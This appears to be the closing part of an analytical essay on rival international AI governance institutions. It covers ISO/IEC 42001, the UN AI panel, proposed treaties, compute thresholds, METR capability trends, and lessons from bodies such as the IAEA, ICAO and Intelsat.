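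If 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, 27 votes in favour would pass the first test, but 11 against would fail the second, so the draft needs 30 in favour. This is slightly stricter than the 71 percent rule in 3GPP. Neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone. Formal opposition seems unusual. The committee's resolutions from October 2024, numbered 344 to 377, passed unanimously unless the record notes otherwise (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024)).

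The US government supports this kind of work. It prefers voluntary, industry-led standards, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to help companies develop them. NIST describes the institute network with a phrase about American values and authoritarian influence that comes from the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which applies it to diplomatic and standard-setting bodies in general. American and Chinese engineers also still draft AI rules together in SC 42, which they can't do in WAICO or the institute network.

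### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system (a set of policies, responsibilities and checks) for organizations that develop, supply or use AI. The committee set up a group to study the idea in October 2019, approved the project a year later and published the standard in December 2023.

Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. Under ISO/IEC 42001, its senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess the risks and choose measures against them. They must also assess how the system could affect individuals and society, for example by unfairly refusing loans to people from one district.

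The bank then compares its measures with a list of 38 in the standard's annex, which cover matters such as data quality, records and the information users receive. It can omit some if it gives reasons. After that, it must monitor the system, audit itself, report the results to its managers and correct any problems. An outside auditor can certify that the bank does all this.

The standard doesn't specify how accurate the loan model must be or which test it must pass, so a certified bank could still use a mediocre model if it had assessed and managed the risks. The institute network's guidance covers how to measure a model but not how a company should act on the result. The two documents could therefore complement each other.

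ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's widely used standards for quality and information security, so a company already audited against those can add this one at a modest cost. Every new certificate and trained auditor makes the standard more expensive to replace. ISO's regular five-year review of it is due by the end of 2028.

European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because it leaves each organization to set its own objectives, while the law is about the safety and rights of people affected by a product. SC 42 cooperates with the European committee, but companies that sell in Europe may end up using both standards.

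The secretariat and the basic structure of ISO/IEC 42001 are fairly settled, but Diab's successor as chair is not. ANSI, which holds the secretariat, will nominate the next chair.

### The UN panel and the first Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer. They write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the UN handles autonomous weapons in separate talks.

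The United States opposed the panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Because each state had one vote, the majority could go ahead, as developing countries had at the ITU in 1979. But the panel can't set rules or make American companies share information about their models.

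The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there with evidence of human rights violations, increased harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI, a network to help countries build skills and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, see these as a foundation for the next Secretary-General to build on. They work for an advocacy group that had proposed such a panel, so they had reason to welcome it.

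The panel's size and mandate are fixed, and the next meeting is set for New York in 2027. It is not yet clear whether governments will use the reports. Members can reconsider the arrangement in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when they are due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which they first committed to the panel and the Dialogue.

### Singapore's framework convention

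In his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked states to "explore all options", including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He did not offer a draft treaty. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake, and compared safeguards to the brakes and traffic lights that let people drive fast.

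A framework convention sets out broad principles and creates institutions, and members add detailed obligations later. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992, to which members added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. The founders left much of the substance open, but some of their choices have lasted. The convention lists the rich countries of 1992 that must help pay for poorer ones, and Singapore and South Korea are not on that list. The members also never agreed on a general voting rule, so they have decided by consensus since their first conference in 1995.

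Balakrishnan said that AI might also need an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the ITU and the IAEA as examples. He wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the "most advanced models", which fits the ITU, where states have equal votes, better than the IAEA with its Board. But he also wanted rigorous testing before companies deploy their systems, which fits the IAEA better because it has inspectors and the ITU does not.

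Singapore has some support. That same week, it joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding government oversight of frontier models instead of self-regulation by companies. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

Such a treaty would conflict with the position Kratsios set out a year earlier. The United States also has little attachment to the climate convention as a model, since President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from it in January 2026. Direct talks may suit Washington better. Garekar mentions early efforts by the United States and China to set up a dialogue on AI safety, which would not need a treaty or a vote.

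### Bridgetown

The most recent call for common rules came at the close of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other's mistakes. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that the framework should include all countries and keep humanity in control of the technology.

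The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, has a different emphasis. It urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and use AI. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. For many of the countries at Bridgetown, safety evidently includes access to the technology, which WAICO also promises its members.

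Guterres can ask for a framework, but only the member states can negotiate one. He left open whether it should be a treaty like the one Singapore has in mind or a looser agreement, and nothing in the American position suggests that Washington would accept binding UN oversight. The timetable is also tight, and although WAICO's founders met a similar one, a single state had led their work. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline and have to persuade governments to meet it.

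## What the historical record predicts for rival AI bodies

The history of a few older bodies can support only conditional predictions about AI, any of which could turn out to be wrong. AI also differs from telegraphs and aircraft in ways that affect almost every prediction. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the leading models and replace them every few months.

### Which terms will be hardest to change

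Older bodies changed rules most easily when one organ could adopt the new text, and least easily when many governments each had to act. On that basis, the table ranks four kinds of founding choice from hardest to easiest to change.

| Founding choice | What happened in an older body | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and votes that change only by ratification | The IAEA has waited 27 years for eight more Board seats | A board with places for the leading AI states |
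| Terms that each state accepts separately | The inspection terms of 1971 remain in about 180 agreements | Separate deals giving inspectors access to each country's developers |
| Shared codes and reference numbers | Most call-sign letters have lasted a century | Codes for reporting incidents, labels for AI-made video |
| Technical rules that one organ adopts | ICAO's Council was voting on the 35th amendment to one annex after 11 years | Methods for testing models |

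If the founders of an AI body reserve seats by treaty and require two-thirds of members to ratify changes, the number of seats will probably stay the same even after the ranking of AI powers that produced it changes. The number of ratifications an amendment needs is therefore the sign to watch. WAICO has less risk of an outdated seat allocation because every member sits on its Council. AI might not follow the historical pattern, because leadership could change faster than it did in nuclear technology and a new leader without a seat could take its technology elsewhere.

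Reference numbers and formats may also spread to bodies that had no part in writing them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, trace how this happened with the pairing of emission targets and timetables. Negotiators took the format from a convention on air pollution into the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, then into the Kyoto Protocol. Most countries still frame their Paris Agreement pledges that way.

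### A threshold counted in calculations

IAEA inspectors use the "significant quantity", roughly the material for one bomb, to judge how large a loss matters. The nearest counterpart in AI is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

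Other proposals set the threshold differently. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest that countries license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require an international body's permission above 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of any model above an agreed threshold.

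Eight kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb in any year, but models trained with 10²⁵ operations keep getting more capable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations falls at that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ in 2023 needs 10²⁴ in 2025 and 10²³ in 2027, well below a threshold of 10²⁵. Developers are also training larger models, so more of them cross the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models but still misses some that would once have worried its drafters.

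Such a number can stay in use after the rule that introduced it is revoked. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later that year California used the same figure in a state law. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, much as ICAO's Council amends an annex. A threshold in thirty national licensing laws would be more like the IAEA's inspection ceiling, which changes only with each state's consent. But changing a threshold doesn't require replacing any equipment, and large developers have a motive to press for a higher one. It would be a bad sign if a treaty set a number without naming a body that could update it.

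### Two years of drafting

The evaluation group METR tracks the longest task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the length grows about a hundredfold in two years. If the trend held, a committee that began with 27-hour models would finish two years later with models that could do 2,700 hours of work, more than a year of one person's time. The table applies the same rate to the time older texts took.

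| Text | Drafting time | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, the 1971 safeguards rules | 9 months | 6-fold |
| IAEA Statute, from Eisenhower's speech to approval | 34 months | 700-fold |
| ISO/IEC 42001, from study group to publication | 50 months | 15,000-fold |

The last figure would mean tasks that take about 200 working years, far beyond anything METR has measured, so it is better read as a warning about extrapolation than as a forecast.

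Some of the uncertainty is statistical. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with less certain estimates of human working times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A change of that size would put the two-year figure between about 67 and 170. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the measure for 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that AI finds two-minute and half-hour tasks almost equally hard, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A tenfold increase in time horizon therefore doesn't represent the same progress everywhere on the scale.

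A larger objection is that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. But even if task length doubled only every 14 months, it would more than triple during two years of drafting.

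Speed matters most for rules that depend on what models can do. A list of hard questions may be useless within a year, while advice to record how many attempts a model had at a question will age slowly. If members have to rewrite tests and thresholds constantly, the people who prepare the revisions will gain influence at the expense of those who wrote the first text. At ISO and the IEC, committee secretariats and chairs prepare the revisions. AI tools could speed up drafting, but they would do less to speed up ratification, which was delayed at ICAO because governments had more urgent business. The time the institute network takes to follow its July 2026 guidance with a text on agents will be an early indication of its speed.

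### Merge, divide the field or fade

Rival rule-makers have tended to merge or fade when their users had to connect with each other. The two telegraph unions gave way to one in 1865 because messages crossed both territories, and 3GPP2 faded after its largest American operator chose the equipment that the operator's part-owner used elsewhere. By contrast, Euratom and the IAEA have both inspected the same European plants since the 1970s, and neither has to replace the other to do its work.

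So far, AI models have little need for a common set of rules. A chatbot that passed a test in Shanghai works just as well in Nairobi even if evaluators in London used a different test. The existing bodies will therefore most likely divide the field, with WAICO concentrating on training and access, the institute network on test methods, and SC 42 on how companies manage AI. Overlaps could still cause harm. Cihon and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and that its members took decades to correct this.

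A merger becomes more likely if AI agents from different companies have to identify themselves to each other and make payments across borders, because a bank can't deal with an agent whose credentials it can't read. Even then, the American and Chinese governments might keep separate systems for security reasons. Mobile phone companies in the 1990s could settle their disputes with licence fees, but fees wouldn't easily resolve governments' fears of each other's technology. Formal liaison between WAICO and SC 42 would be a sign of convergence, while government purchasing rules that accept only one camp's tests would be a sign of divergence.

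The institute network is more likely to fade than WAICO. It has no treaty, so it could end if its members stopped meeting. States rarely leave organizations they have joined by treaty, so WAICO could last a long time even if it achieved little.

### Kenya's two memberships

Kenya appears to be the only member of the institute network that also signed WAICO's agreement. It could propose that WAICO base a safety test on the network's public guidance. With all 38 WAICO members present, the proposal would need 26 votes, and the 13 African members on SESEC's list could supply half of them.

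Earlier cases suggest caution about expecting members of two rival bodies to bring them together. The Japanese and Korean standards bodies belonged to both 3GPP and 3GPP2 but did not unite them. West Germany and its partners did get Euratom and the IAEA to share inspections, but they had leverage because the superpowers wanted them to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kenya has no leading AI developer and nothing comparable to withhold.

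Kenya also has to staff both memberships. Cihon and colleagues note that a fragmented system spreads a country's resources over many bodies and especially limits poorer countries. China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kenyan officials may therefore find it easier to take part in Shanghai than in the network. The United States could also become reluctant to share unpublished test results with a WAICO member.

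A link between the rival bodies is more likely to form in SC 42, where American and Chinese engineers already vote on the same drafts. Kenya would matter more if other countries were in the same position. A link would become more likely if Brazil or Indonesia joined the institute network, or if WAICO's first technical guide drew on the network's work.

### Companies or treaties

Airlines kept the old landing system after ICAO had chosen a replacement, and more than a hundred countries adopted the Basel accord without a treaty because banks wanted access to foreign lenders. For AI test methods, labels and management standards, what companies adopt will probably also matter more than which agreement their governments have signed.

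Treaties matter more when a body needs to carry out inspections. IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant only because a state has agreed to it, whereas under a voluntary standard an AI company decides how much of an unreleased model to show. Governments could also deal directly with AI companies, because there are so few leading developers. Software is cheaper to replace than airport transmitters, so adopting a standard early may bind AI companies less than it bound airlines. The evidence on this will come from contracts, especially if banks, insurers and ministries start to require a particular certificate.

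### One new body or several

Proposals for new institutions differ mainly over how many bodies there should be and who should found them. Ho and colleagues (including Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote *Rational Design*) describe four models, each with precedents. They leave open whether new or existing organizations should fill these roles. For each model, the table adds the closest body that existed in late 2026.

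| Model | Precedent | Nearest body in 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who report on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | The UN scientific panel | Political pressure on the science |
| An organization that sets safety standards and may check compliance | ICAO, the IAEA | None, though SC 42 and the institute network write voluntary guidance | Standards that keep up with AI |
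| A partnership that spreads access to AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | WAICO, in part | Technology that is also dangerous |
| A joint safety research project | CERN, the physics laboratory | The institute network, in part | Access to companies' models |

No body checks compliance, and compliance checking is where states give up the most control. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists proposals to give AI work to existing bodies, including ICAO, the ITU and the International Maritime Organization. ICAO already has a fast way to amend technical rules, but an existing body would also bring its current allocation of seats and voting rules.

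Cihon and colleagues compare having one central body for AI governance with having many. A central body has more political weight and is cheaper for poor countries to attend. But it is slow to create, liable to fail all at once, and easier for lobbyists to capture because they need to influence only one place. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies cooperate, fill gaps or contradict each other.

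Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of states that would set minimum standards for how countries regulate advanced AI. A new organization would certify the countries that met them. Certified countries would ban imports of AI-dependent goods from uncertified ones, and could also deny them specialized chips. Countries would have to enforce the ban to keep their own certificates, so violators would be punished by default, whereas most agreements rely on members making an effort to punish them.

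The plan resembles a system that already works in aviation, where states may refuse to recognize certificates that fall short of ICAO's requirements. Its weakness is that it needs large markets to take part, and Trager and colleagues concede that if a few left, others could follow. China's partners in WAICO could also buy from China instead, so exclusion would hurt them less than it would have hurt a bank shut out of New York and London in 1988.

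One proposal is that the board of an international AI organization, like the IAEA's, could reserve places for whichever states are most advanced at the time. The founders' definition of "advanced" would then have lasting effects. Australia kept its place on the IAEA's Board because the formula for choosing members counted uranium. A formula for AI that counted chip-making equipment would favour the Netherlands, and one that counted users would favour India.

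**Votes in proportion to money.** Forethought proposes a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, eight other founders would share 15 percent, and countries that don't train large models without permission would get 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale, but companies that bought shares would get no votes. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

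Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* draws on the history of Intelsat, in which the United States began with a majority and lost it within a decade. The paper does not claim that this model is clearly better than alternatives such as CERN. The main doubt is whether the United States would have to give way again. European governments had leverage over Intelsat because they controlled the European end of every call. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea now have some leverage through the chip supply chain, but a country that controlled AGI might soon need its partners much less. To address this, Forethought proposes dividing the encrypted AI model among the founders and giving each of them a switch that can shut down the data centres.

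In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The following month Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian political scientist, told the news site Lenta.ru that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of the most advanced work, the number of users and how easily AI spreads into other systems.

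Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but nobody can tell from a data centre's accounts whether someone has copied a model. Inspectors could count the chips, and Trager and colleagues want governments to explore a registry that gives each chip an identity number. Their plan leaves contact with companies to national regulators, partly to keep foreign inspectors from learning leading developers' secrets. West Germany and Japan raised the same worry in 1970.

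### Founding early or waiting

The case for founding a body early rests mostly on speed. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate will come too late to influence how companies build such AI. Small groups also reach agreement faster. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut in the round that began in 1986.

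One reason to wait is that a small group writes rules that suit itself. "Every nation needs a seat at the table", Guterres said at WAICO's launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). States that have no say may set up a rival, and China presented WAICO partly as an answer to complaints about being excluded. Waiting also lets founders learn more about a technology they understand poorly.

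Wide membership also has a drawback, because negotiators weaken commitments to include reluctant states. Cihon and colleagues give the Paris Agreement as an example. Its drafters left out most legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States withdrew anyway.

The 1971 safeguards rules show that a large group can work quickly, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already settled that there would be inspections and set a deadline for concluding the agreements. This suggests a compromise for AI. A small group could start with test methods, which it can easily revise, and a wider group could then decide seats and votes under a deadline. However, once the small group has working rules, it may lose interest in the second stage.

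### What a review clause can do

A review clause can preserve that second stage, but its effect depends on what happens if the review fails. At Intelsat the interim terms continued, which favoured the United States, and the ITU's repeated reviews of its telecommunication regulations have changed nothing. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, giving up the chance to bargain over its renewal.

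Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless members renew it. Sunset clauses could also make a body easier to found. If states bargain harder over terms they expect to last, as Fearon argues, an end date should lower the stakes.

Letting a whole organization expire is risky, so founders could choose a milder penalty for missing a deadline. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If the American share of the votes fell by three points for each year of delay, it would drop from 52 to 49 percent after one year, and the United States would lose its majority on ordinary questions. That would give the strongest member a reason to finish the talks, though it might also refuse to sign in the first place.

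The votes, seats and computing thresholds that founders set could expire every few years with little disruption to users. Labels and data formats need longer guarantees, because companies will build products around them. ICAO gave airlines protection dates for the same reason, and those dates also helped to keep the old landing system in place.
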